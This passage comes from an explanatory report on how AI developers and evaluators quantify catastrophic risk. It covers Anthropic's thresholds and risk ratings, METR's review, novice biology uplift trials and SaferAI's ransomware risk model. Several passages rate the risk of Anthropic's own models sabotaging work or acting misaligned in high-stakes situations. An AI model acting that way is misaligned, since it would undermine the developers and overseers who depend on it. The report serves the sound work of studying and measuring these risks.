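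This at least sets the threshold relative to what Anthropic fears, with a margin for reacting, but it doesn't give a probability of harm at any of these speeds. Anthropic wrote in the August report that its staff had no consensus on how likely the harm was. That is a fair reason not to publish a single figure, but the company could have published the spread of its employees' estimates.

A number also constrains a developer only if the developer honours it. Mowshowitz no longer takes such thresholds literally. He expects that a company would change or work around a threshold if a harmless-seeming model technically crossed it, and would treat an obviously dangerous model as over the threshold even if it technically wasn't. He would prefer companies to honour a crossed threshold even when they think the case shouldn't count, because people in a hurry to release a model are likely to rationalise.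 But Anthropic's July revision seems to have improved the definition, and a rule against changing thresholds would have prevented it.

### Numbers without a link to harm

A developer can also set precise thresholds that have no clear connection to danger. xAI's draft framework included specific capability thresholds. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyberattack skills. The final framework, published the next month, omitted the thresholds.

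The thresholds may have been too low, in which case xAI was right to drop them, or they may have correctly signalled a danger just before xAI dropped them. A threshold on a test score is easier to check than a "meaningful" increase in risk. But unless the developer explains what a given score implies about an attacker's chance of success, outsiders can't assess how much it matters when a model passes the threshold or when the company deletes it. NVIDIA's framework has a similar weakness. The company scores risks by multiplying likelihood, severity and observability, but SaferAI found no sign that it had connected the formula to any particular scenario for how harm would occur.

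Anthropic went further in August with an internal test called CoBench, made up of research problems its staff had already solved. The score is the share of problems for which a model can find the root cause. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its whole research staff would score about 85%. Model 2, an unreleased system, scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably, which lowers that model's score, so the difference may overstate the improvement. The 85% mark ties a test score to a capability threshold, so critics can dispute the specific figure and argue for, say, 70% or 95% instead.

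### "Very low", "low" and what moved them

Anthropic's risk reports were supposed to add the missing assessment of harm. The company introduced them in February 2026 as reports that "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the first one gave its ratings in words. *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's own models "very low but not negligible", and gave the same rating to the risk that the models would help people make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. It rated the risk from automated research "very low", and the risk from new kinds of weapons low "but with substantial uncertainty".

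Anthropic did not give a probability for any of these ratings, but it did put a figure on another phrase. In a footnote, it gave a proportional increase of 50% or more as an example of a "very large increase" in the likelihood of a global catastrophe. It explained that a 50% increase would add expected harm about half as large as the harm already expected from such catastrophes. The ratio is clear, but Anthropic gave no starting probability to apply it to.

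The two lowest labels are hard to tell apart even within Anthropic's February report. Its summary table rates the risk from automated research "very low", while the section on that risk calls it "low for the time being". The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the August rating for automated research stayed at "low", though with noticeably less conviction. Whether the rating rose therefore depends on which February wording one starts from.

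A single label can also hide an increase. In April 2026, Anthropic judged the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". The added clause was useful, because the label alone would have suggested that nothing had changed. But readers could not tell from it whether the risk had risen by a tenth or become ten times as large.

By August, two of the February ratings had changed. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its rating for the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. (Misalignment is when a model acts against what its developers or users intend.) According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thought its detailed argument would "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but chose the higher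 rating because it had become less sure of the argument.

This seems like a sensible reason to raise a rating. If events have surprised the people who made an estimate, they should give more weight to the possibility that their reasoning is wrong. Anthropic could have used numbers to show how much more. Suppose it had put the risk at 1 in 10,000 if its argument was sound and 1 in 100 if it wasn't. Raising the chance that the argument was unsound from 1% to 10% would increase the total risk from about 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 900. These invented figures illustrate how a loss of confidence can matter more than any detail of the argument.

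In the other change, Anthropic retrospectively raised its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low" after finding that some of its safeguards had been off. The gap had lasted eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this and correcting its rating. But the ratings can't show how much the gap mattered. The cybersecurity incidents also led to a move from "very low" to "low", and nobody outside the company can tell whether the two increases were of similar size.

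Mowshowitz considers "low" the minimum for misalignment risk and leans towards "medium", while noting that he knows of no strict definition separating the labels. He may think a catastrophe is more likely than Anthropic does, or he may agree on the probability but think it too high to be called "low". He disputes several of Anthropic's arguments, which suggests that they disagree at least partly about the probability, but the labels alone don't distinguish that from a disagreement about what "low" means.

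### What METR could check

Anthropic let METR, the non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, examine one of the February ratings. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concerns the claim that Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. Most of Anthropic's automated tests in this area had become too easy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it.

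The lowest answer an employee could choose was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. METR pointed out that someone who chose it might have had any probability from 0 to 50% in mind. Sixteen people who all thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answers as sixteen who all thought it was 0.1%, so the word was far too vague for the purpose even with a number attached. METR recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely", defined as below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage. It described the 1% option as closer to representing "very low", which is about as close as either organisation came to giving a figure for that label. But that figure would be for the chance that a model could replace a researcher, and the chance of a catastrophe would presumably be much lower.

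METR also found problems with how Anthropic had collected and reported the answers. Five employees had at first chosen something higher than the lowest option. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR worried that following up only with these five could push the results towards lower risk, though it had no reason to think that Anthropic had applied strong pressure. One of the five never directly answered the question, but METR noted that Anthropic's original report had counted that person among those who thought the model fell short. METR expected the company to correct this.

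The survey also covered only part of the danger. AI might carry out all the experiments and analysis while humans still chose the direction of research. Progress could then speed up dramatically even though the model had not replaced everyone. Anthropic's threshold covers this case because it includes a doubling of the rate of progress.

METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low. It based this mostly on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in the report, METR would probably have disagreed. The review can't confirm a probability, because Anthropic hadn't given one. METR could check whether the evidence pointed towards low risk and whether Anthropic had described it accurately, but "very low" was too vague for METR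 to show that the true risk was, say, three times too high for the label.

METR had better access than most outsiders. It saw the survey questions, an internal review of the report and some results from Anthropic's monitoring of the pace of AI progress, but only summaries of the conversations with the five employees. It did not review the sections on chemical and biological weapons, where the gap in safeguards was later discovered. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review but allowed METR to publish it without removing anything. METR hopes to limit the company's control to redactions in future.

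Outside review of this kind is still mostly optional. Anthropic's policy requires it only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in other cases, but according to Mowshowitz, it had not done so for the August report.

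## What controlled trials can say about uplift

A controlled trial measures what people manage to do with a model, whereas Anthropic's survey of 16 employees collected opinions about what a model could do. Trials are best suited to measuring the chance that a certain kind of person completes a certain task, which is one of the quantities that an "increase" might refer to.

In an uplift trial, such as OpenAI's 2024 study, researchers recruit people who resemble the actors in a threat model and randomly choose some of them to get an AI model in addition to the baseline tools. The rest are the control group. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ from people who don't, for example by being better with computers. If the groups are randomly assigned and large enough, they should be about equally able, so a large difference in results probably comes from the model.

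Researchers also need an outcome to measure. They can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use a stand-in task, such as harmless laboratory work that requires similar skills, or a written plan. Written tasks are quick and give every participant a score, but a good plan may still fail in a laboratory. Laboratory work is closer to what an attacker would have to do, but it takes weeks, and so many novices fail that there are few successes to compare. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend checking whether performance on a stand-in predicts performance on similar tasks before relying on it. They also recommend adding a third arm in which the AI works alone, to show whether participants contribute anything or just pass on the model's answers.

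### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported what was then the largest trial of novices doing complex biology in a physical laboratory. The research group Active Site ran the trial from June to August 2025. It recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. It randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet, with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use AI models as well.

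The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. At the start, these included Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, the Gemini 2.5 series, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.5. GPT-5 became available in the seventh week, and Claude Opus 4.1 a few days before the end. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges.

Participants worked on five harmless tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to request. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four participants with AI completed all three, as did five without it.

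| Task | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | 95% confidence interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Pipetting | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Molecular cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| RNA measurement | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

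A confidence interval is, roughly, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data. None of these differences was statistically significant, though the one in cell culture came close. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of those without, and this difference was significant. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average.

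Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also looked at how far participants got. They divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for every step except the last one in molecular cloning. Using a statistical model that combined the results of all five tasks, they estimated that AI made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true value under the model, was 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that AI helped at all was about 86% under the same model.

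The pooled estimate is probably the most useful number from the trial because it includes far more successes than the main outcome. But the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less trust than one planned in advance.

Participants' experience also suggests that the help was modest. Both groups most often named YouTube as their most helpful resource. For molecular cloning, the models frequently gave incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

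### How many people a trial needs

Only nine people completed the core tasks. If two more people with AI had finished, their group would have had more successes than the internet group. Active Site had planned for many more people to finish, assuming rates of 18.8% in the internet group and 40.4% in the AI group. Specialists and experienced forecasters surveyed for a companion study expected lower rates, but still predicted 12% and 27%.

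A standard calculation shows why low success rates are such a problem. Suppose 5% of novices succeed without a model and 15% succeed with it. Researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this difference (the trial's "power"), and they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if the model has no effect. The number of people they need in each arm is approximately:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ (0.15 − 0.05)² ≈ 137

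The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle term reflects how much the results vary by chance. The last term is the square of the difference the researchers hope to detect, so small differences need very large trials.

| Success without the model | Success with the model | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 46 |
| 5% | 15% | 137 |
| 5% | 10% | 431 |
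| 5% | 7.5% | 1,466 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 1,055 |

So a trial would need 274 people in total to have a good chance of detecting a tripling from 5%, and more than 860 to detect a doubling. The last row is the invented example from earlier, in which a model makes novices ten times as likely to build a weapon. Even that increase would take more than 2,000 participants to detect reliably, because almost everyone in both groups would fail.

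Hong and colleagues calculated that, with the success rate they saw in the internet group, their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95% power for the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, and give a fivefold increase as an example. Detecting that increase from a 5% starting point would take about 76 people per arm, almost exactly what Active Site had. But a developer that plans its trial around a fivefold increase accepts that it may miss a doubling.

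### The same generation of models on written questions

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect. Researchers from Scale AI, which supplies AI training data and tests models, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer. Ten people from backgrounds such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47, with technical backgrounds and some programming experience, worked on longer computing tasks, usually one each. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most complex problems.

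Access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On a test of practical virology questions, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while expert virologists using the internet scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

Zhang and colleagues describe the overall effect as making novices 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The interval is for an odds ratio, and the 4.16 appears to be one too. Odds compare the chance of success with the chance of failure, so they grow faster than accuracy does. An increase in accuracy from 5% to a little over 17% is about 3.5-fold, which is still far more than Active Site's 1.42.

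The choice of models doesn't explain the gap, since participants in both studies used o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Refusals don't seem to explain it either, because Active Site had removed the classifiers and about 90% of the AI users in the Scale AI and SecureBio study showed no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards.

The most likely explanation is the kind of task. A model can answer a written question directly, and the person only has to pass the answer on. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, scoring 49% on one test of molecular biology, compared with 25% for novices with AI. In a laboratory, where a wrong answer can ruin days of effort, the person has to turn the answer into physical work and notice when something has gone wrong. The novices would have struggled with that. When people with AI said they were 100% confident in an answer, they were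 right only about 45% of the time.

The one test on which AI didn't help supports this explanation. The researchers had given all participants the scientific paper they needed for a long virology problem, and the group with AI scored 53%, compared with 58% for the group without it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need to search for information, the part of the task where AI would have helped most. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this problem, so the result is not very reliable.

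The study's design also has a weakness. The ten people who answered the written questions alternated between working with and without AI, rather than being assigned to either at random. Comparing each person with themselves evens out differences in ability, but the results still depend on how ten people happened to use the models.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Converted from a ratio of odds to a ratio of success rates, the interval of 2.63 to 6.87 becomes roughly 2.4 to 5.3, which slightly overlaps with Active Site's range of 0.74 to 2.62. The tasks are also so different that there is no reason to expect the same uplift on both. The laboratory trial is better evidence of how much the models of mid-2025 helped a novice make something. The written study is more useful as an early warning, because knowledge is one of the things a novice lacks.

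Neither study settles how much hands-on skill holds novices back. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a laboratory pilot the company ran with eight people in 2024. Anthropic saw no uplift, but even the people without AI did surprisingly well. The protocols were basic, and eight people are far too few to show much. Still, more than half of Active Site's internet group also succeeded at cell culture, a task the researchers had expected to be difficult without a mentor.

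### Anthropic's bars of 2.8 and 5

Anthropic once put numbers on how much uplift it considered acceptable, in the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a document describing the model's capabilities and safety tests. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used the internet, and the others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

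Anthropic judged that uplift of 2.8 times or less would "keep risk at acceptable levels", and that uplift of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. It attributed both figures to its "threat analysis" but did not show the calculation alongside them. It considered a written trial a much weaker stand-in for real events, which also depend on hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence, but it used similar thresholds for the trial to be cautious.

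The control group scored 25% on average. People with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, which Anthropic reported as an uplift of 1.70 times, and people with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times. Every participant made at least one critical error. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 did not need stronger safeguards. The uplift from Opus 4 was also below 2.8 times, but close enough that the company could not rule out that the model needed them, and it released Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards.

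This decision was sensible because the trial was too small to distinguish an uplift of 2.53 times from one of 2.8 times. Anthropic reported the scores as 25% ± 13% and 63% ± 13%. If the 13% is the standard deviation among about nine people per group, the true uplift could plausibly have been between 1.8 and 3.6 times.

No model could have reached the upper bar of 5 times uplift, because the control group scored 25% and even a perfect score would have been only 4 times that. Anthropic also gave an alternative bar, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If this means a difference of 80 percentage points, it was impossible too, since a model would have needed a score of 105%.

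This probably happened because Anthropic applied a threshold meant for real-world success to rubric scores. A person whose plan improves from 25% to 63% on a rubric is not necessarily 2.5 times as likely to obtain a weapon. If both versions of the plan contain a fatal error, the chance of success may be close to zero either way. Still, as with Anthropic's definition of a doubled rate of AI progress, the threshold was specific enough for outsiders to find the mistake.

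### Significant and meaningful differences

We need a bar of this kind to interpret a trial that finds no significant difference. That finding means only that the data don't rule out zero effect, and the data may also be compatible with a dangerous one. Active Site's main result, for example, is compatible with AI cutting novices' chance of completing the core tasks by three-quarters, and also with AI multiplying it by 2.6.

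To show that there is no meaningful difference, researchers have to choose the smallest increase that would matter and then show that the true increase is probably below it. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend this approach, called equivalence testing, whenever a result is not significant. Active Site's pooled estimate of uplift on a typical laboratory task has an upper limit of 2.62. That uplift would count as acceptable under Anthropic's bar of 2.8, but a bar of 2 would leave the question open, and the trial can't determine which bar is right. This comparison is only an illustration, since Anthropic set its bar for acquiring a weapon rather than for a single laboratory task.

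The opposite mistake is to treat a statistically significant difference as a meaningful one. In a trial with 10,000 people per arm, an increase from 5% to 5.7% would be significant but might matter very little. In Active Site's trial, regular attenders with AI did significantly better at cell culture, by a factor of about 1.28. For someone who needs to complete all three core tasks, this helps only if they can also complete molecular cloning, which more than 80% of each group failed.

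### What Anthropic uses in 2026

In its 2026 system cards, Anthropic relies on expert ratings and counts of critical errors instead of the two multiples. The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biologists with doctoral-level training had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Anthropic checked each protocol for 18 critical errors, any of which would make the procedure fail. It would consider the result notable if people using the model averaged fewer than 1.8 errors.

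The 12 people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, and the 10 with the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The internet-only group, which had only six people, did significantly worse than the Mythos Preview group. The best protocols still had two critical errors, so nobody produced one that would have worked.

Counting critical errors is better than using a ratio of marks because the count is much more closely related to whether the plan would succeed. But a single critical error makes a protocol fail, so a group could meet the 1.8 bar without producing one working protocol. The bar is therefore useful as an early warning but is a poor measure of the probability of success. The results are also noisy because the groups are small. In an earlier trial, people using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical errors, fewer than people using the newer Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.5 group had four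 days rather than three to complete the 16 hours, which may have helped, or the difference may have been chance.

Anthropic asked more than a dozen specialists to work with Mythos Preview on catastrophic scenarios and rate its help from 0 to 4. A 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, and a 4 means it offers rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading specialist. Anthropic treats a median of 2 as a meaningful sign that a model has reached the threshold for known weapons. For new kinds of weapons, it looks for a 4 from at least a third of the experts, and from no fewer than three. The median for Mythos Preview was 2, and nobody gave it a 4.

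Anthropic has another reason to define the levels of help carefully. In the same card, it acknowledged that, on a very literal reading of its policy, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave "significant help" to people trying to develop new weapons, because the models made those people more productive in general. In the June card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model was below the threshold for new weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that without safeguards, the model could "significantly uplift" well-resourced attackers.

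In the card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which followed the August risk report, Anthropic describes an exercise that is even further from a controlled trial. Five teams, each made up of a biologist with a doctorate and an expert in using AI, designed defences against an engineered crop disease. The two teams with a specialist in plant disease scored slightly higher on average, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

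This is a reasonable way to test whether a model can replace scarce expertise, which is now the criterion in Anthropic's threshold for new weapons. It does not measure uplift, because no team worked without the model, although seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without it.

The old multiples may have disappeared partly because Anthropic no longer needed them. It treats its most capable models as having reached the threshold for known weapons and applies the matching safeguards, though it can't be sure they have. Anthropic says it may spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold when the protections are already in place, and may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier. This saves effort, but nobody then learns how large the uplift has become, which outsiders would need to know to judge whether the safeguards are strong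 enough.

### What trials leave out

A terrorist might try much harder than the participants in these trials. Active Site paid its participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, while most of the people answering written questions for Scale AI and SecureBio were staff with no bonus for good performance. It isn't obvious how extra effort would change the uplift, because a very determined person might get more out of a model but might also be more likely to succeed without one. Trials also measure only what happens once somebody tries, not how many people would try.

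The trial was also limited by time. Active Site's participants had at most 156 hours in the laboratory and were not allowed to study at home, whereas an attacker could keep going for a year. Hong and colleagues partly address this with their step-by-step analysis, reasoning that people who get further may be more likely to finish eventually. That is plausible, but the trial ended too soon to test it. Other features of the trial made success easier than it would be for a real attacker. Participants had a working laboratory and all the materials, and they did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. The researchers warn against concluding that novices could set up a laboratory or carry out the whole process by themselves.

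A trial can also be outdated by the time it is published. Active Site finished its trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026, by which time Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. On the virology test where novices with mid-2025 models scored 27.7%, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scores 58% by itself, though on an updated version of the test. Hong and colleagues say their results are not a worst-case estimate, since both the models and people's skill in using them will improve.

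To deal with this, Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to predict a new model's uplift from its scores on automated tests. Researchers would then run a new trial only as a spot check or when the predicted uplift was too high. The idea is promising, but it requires many comparable trials, and few exist. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* listed one for Anthropic and none for six other developers, although it left out OpenAI's 2024 study. The predictions would also be least reliable when developers needed them most, for models much more capable than any in the earlier trials.

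Expert panels are faster than trials, but very small ones can give misleading results. Of the three chemistry experts who rated Mythos 5.1, two put its help on a par with a knowledgeable specialist's, and the third gave it a 0. Larger panels have a similar problem when the result depends on a cut-off. If exactly a third of all qualified experts would give a model a 4, which is enough to meet Anthropic's standard for new weapons, a random panel of 12 would still fall short of the required four experts about 39% of the time.

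In response to these limits, Anthropic says it combines trials, expert ratings and automated tests rather than relying on any single test, and it has applied safeguards when the results were unclear. It also defends written trials as "imperfect proxies" that can still show a model could plausibly help a non-expert attacker more than the internet does. That is a fair defence of using them as warnings, but it doesn't justify treating a multiple from a written trial as a multiple of real-world risk, and Anthropic doesn't claim that it does. In the Opus 4 card, Anthropic wrote that it was not sure how uplift on a test translates into real-world uplift, and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model.

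## How threat modelling turns a capability into a risk estimate

This kind of probabilistic model has to supply everything a test leaves out: how many people attempt an attack, how often they try, what else they have to get right, how well their targets defend themselves, and how much damage a successful attack does.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, put figures on all of these for ransomware, in which criminals steal and encrypt an organisation's data and demand money. One of their scenarios concerns groups of about ten criminals who attack small and medium-sized businesses. Without help from AI, the expected losses are:

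10 groups × 200 attempts per group per year × 6.4% chance of success × $0.8 million per success ≈ $102 million per year

The 6.4% comes from multiplying the chances of completing each step of the attack. The steps include spreading through the victim's network (65%), collecting files worth stealing (90%), and encrypting data so that the victim can't easily recover it (80%).

If an AI model made spreading through the network certain to succeed and changed nothing else, expected losses would rise to about $157 million. Doing the same for collecting files would raise them only to about $113 million, because attackers already succeed at that step nine times out of ten. If the model improved none of the steps but let each group make twice as many attempts, losses would rise to $204 million. If businesses improved their backups enough to halve the chance that the encryption step succeeds, losses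 would halve, whatever the model scored on a hacking test. An analyst who knew only that score couldn't tell which of these figures to expect.

### Choosing scenarios and splitting them up

The calculation follows a six-step method that researchers at SaferAI set out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. Analysts first choose scenarios, split each into quantities they can estimate, and estimate the risk without AI. They then choose indicators of what an AI model can do, estimate how AI changes each quantity, and combine the results.

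A scenario consists of an attacker, a target and a type of attack. SaferAI's example uses existing lists of each, with attackers ranging from amateur hackers to the most capable nation-states, which give 560 possible combinations. Murray and colleagues grouped similar targets and removed unrealistic combinations, near-duplicates, and those where they expected AI to make little difference. They also favoured attacks that had been common. After several rounds of discussion with four cybersecurity experts, they had nine scenarios: phishing by amateurs, theft of data for extortion, theft of passwords for resale, attacks that overload a website, ransomware against small and large businesses, sabotage of small and large infrastructure, and espionage by a leading state.

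This selection makes the work manageable but could miss attacks that only AI makes possible. SaferAI's researchers argue that such attacks are probably a small part of the risk over the next 12 months, which is plausible for ordinary cybercrime. But for an attack that nobody attempts today, the baseline number of attempts is zero, so analysts have no past rate to adjust. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists identifying unprecedented events among the field's unsolved problems.

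The analysts then split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success, and the damage per success. They divide the probability further, using a public catalogue of 14 goals that attackers pursue, such as gaining entry or avoiding detection. Murray and colleagues included a goal only if failing at it would end the attack. If an attacker needs every step, the probabilities multiply. If either of two routes will do and the attacker can try both, the chance that at least one works is:

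1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

If one route has a 30% chance of success and the other has an independent 20% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 44%. If choosing one route rules out the other, the analysts model the choice separately.

### The baseline without AI

For the baseline, Murray and colleagues used crime statistics, surveys and case studies, mostly from before attackers widely used AI. Estimating the baseline takes a lot of judgement, as the damage figure in the ransomware scenario shows. They estimated an average ransom of $550,000 and assumed that 30% of victims pay, which gives an average of $165,000 per successful attack. They then added $650,000 for recovery. One large survey suggested that more than half of victims pay, but Murray and colleagues preferred the lower figure, partly because the survey seemed to have asked about each company's worst incident.

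Data on failed attacks are even scarcer. Criminals publicise only their successes, and victims may keep quiet or never notice an attack. An analyst therefore has to estimate a success rate without knowing how many attempts there were.

Murray and colleagues checked their ransomware baseline against what criminals seem to earn. The baseline implies revenue of about $210,000 per gang member per year. If everyone in the business earned roughly that much, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million a year. The cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis put the total for 2024 at $813 million. This makes the baseline plausible, although errors in the estimated number of attempts and chance of success could still offset each other.

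SaferAI also tested whether an expert reviewer would notice bad estimates. The researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a scenario, along with the reasons given for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. When they reduced the chance of collecting the victim's files from 90% to 25%, he replied that this step was unlikely to be much of an obstacle. For the other two, he said only that the figures seemed a little high. The result is mildly reassuring, but the researchers tested only one reviewer and had warned him that some values might be false.

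### From a benchmark score to a probability

To estimate the effect of AI, analysts need to measure what a given model can do. SaferAI's researchers chose benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that anyone can run on a new model. They consider uplift trials more informative but too expensive to repeat for every model. Murray and colleagues used two: Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which contains real software flaws that companies had paid people to find.

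Nobody has data that directly link a Cybench score to criminals' success rate, so the researchers used expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probability estimates from specialists. They ranked the tasks by difficulty, picked five from each benchmark, and asked the experts to imagine an AI model that could reliably solve one of these tasks and everything easier, but usually failed at anything harder. They then asked the experts to estimate how likely criminals with full access to this model would be to complete a particular step of the attack.

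Suppose the experts' estimates for one step are 50% without AI, 55% with a model that can solve task A, and 70% with a model that can also solve the harder task B. When a new model solves A but not B, an analyst can use 55%, or a value between 55% and 70% if the model's ability falls between the two tasks. The experts don't need to meet again for each release.

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each quantity and task, every expert gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay within the range. The researchers chose this format because it reduces overconfidence. The experts worked alone at first, then discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by experienced forecasters, and finally gave revised estimates without having to reach a consensus.

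The procedure was demanding because each expert had to provide 50 sets of estimates per round for the ransomware scenario, covering ten quantities at five levels of ability. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a value three times lower. Another gave the same answer for all five tasks, as if it made no difference whether the AI model could solve the hardest or only the easiest.

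The experts' discussion also shows how much a benchmark misses. Some thought that the main barrier to joining a ransomware operation was not technical, since one well-known operation had required a deposit of one bitcoin. Others doubted that groups would want to make many more attacks, because this might attract the police. The experts particularly disagreed about whether a model that was good at hacking would also be good at negotiating a ransom. Murray and colleagues linked negotiation to Cybench because strong encryption puts pressure on the victim to pay, but they acknowledged that neither benchmark was a good fit.

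Real AI models don't solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty. The best result available for BountyBench came from an OpenAI system that had solved five of the 47 tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. To convert this into a single level, Murray and colleagues added up the ranks to get 113, then found the longest run of ranks, starting from 1 (the easiest), that added up to no more than 113. That run ended at 14, so they treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had actually solved only two of those, along with three much harder ones. The system had also had three tries at each task, whereas the experts were imagining a model that succeeded reliably.

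This weakens the connection between the benchmark and the final estimate, even if the experts answer every question perfectly. Ziosi and colleagues consider it an open problem whether capability tests can support conclusions about real-world effects at all, especially when several AI systems interact. They also find no settled way to combine benchmarks with incident reports, usage data and uplift trials in one risk model. SaferAI's method could in principle use all of these, but so far it assigns one benchmark to each quantity. With two benchmarks, experts would have to consider every pair of results, which means 25 combinations instead of five.

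### Combining the estimates

The last step is to combine the estimates without losing track of how uncertain they are. Murray and colleagues fit a curve to each expert's range and best guess, then run a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the same calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. On each run, the computer picks one expert, draws a value from each of that expert's curves, and works out the year's expected losses:

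Expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

Using one expert at a time preserves the relationships between that expert's estimates, since someone who expects many more attackers may also expect more attempts. The results of 100,000 runs form a distribution, which lets an analyst make statements like "if a model can solve this task, there is a 90% chance that expected annual losses exceed $1 billion."

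The distribution represents the experts' uncertainty about the expected, or average, loss rather than how much losses vary from year to year. If experts were certain that an attack had a 1% chance per year of causing $10 billion in damage, the simulation would return $100 million every time, and the output would not show that a $10 billion loss was possible. SaferAI's researchers warn that their method probably underestimates risks dominated by rare, extreme events, and they recommend modelling those separately. Ziosi and colleagues list how to present such estimates as another open problem, because a simple score is easy to use but can hide both the uncertainty and the different ways harm could occur.

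The width of an expert's range can also change the average. For quantities without a natural upper limit, such as the number of attackers, the researchers use a curve whose mean is:

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

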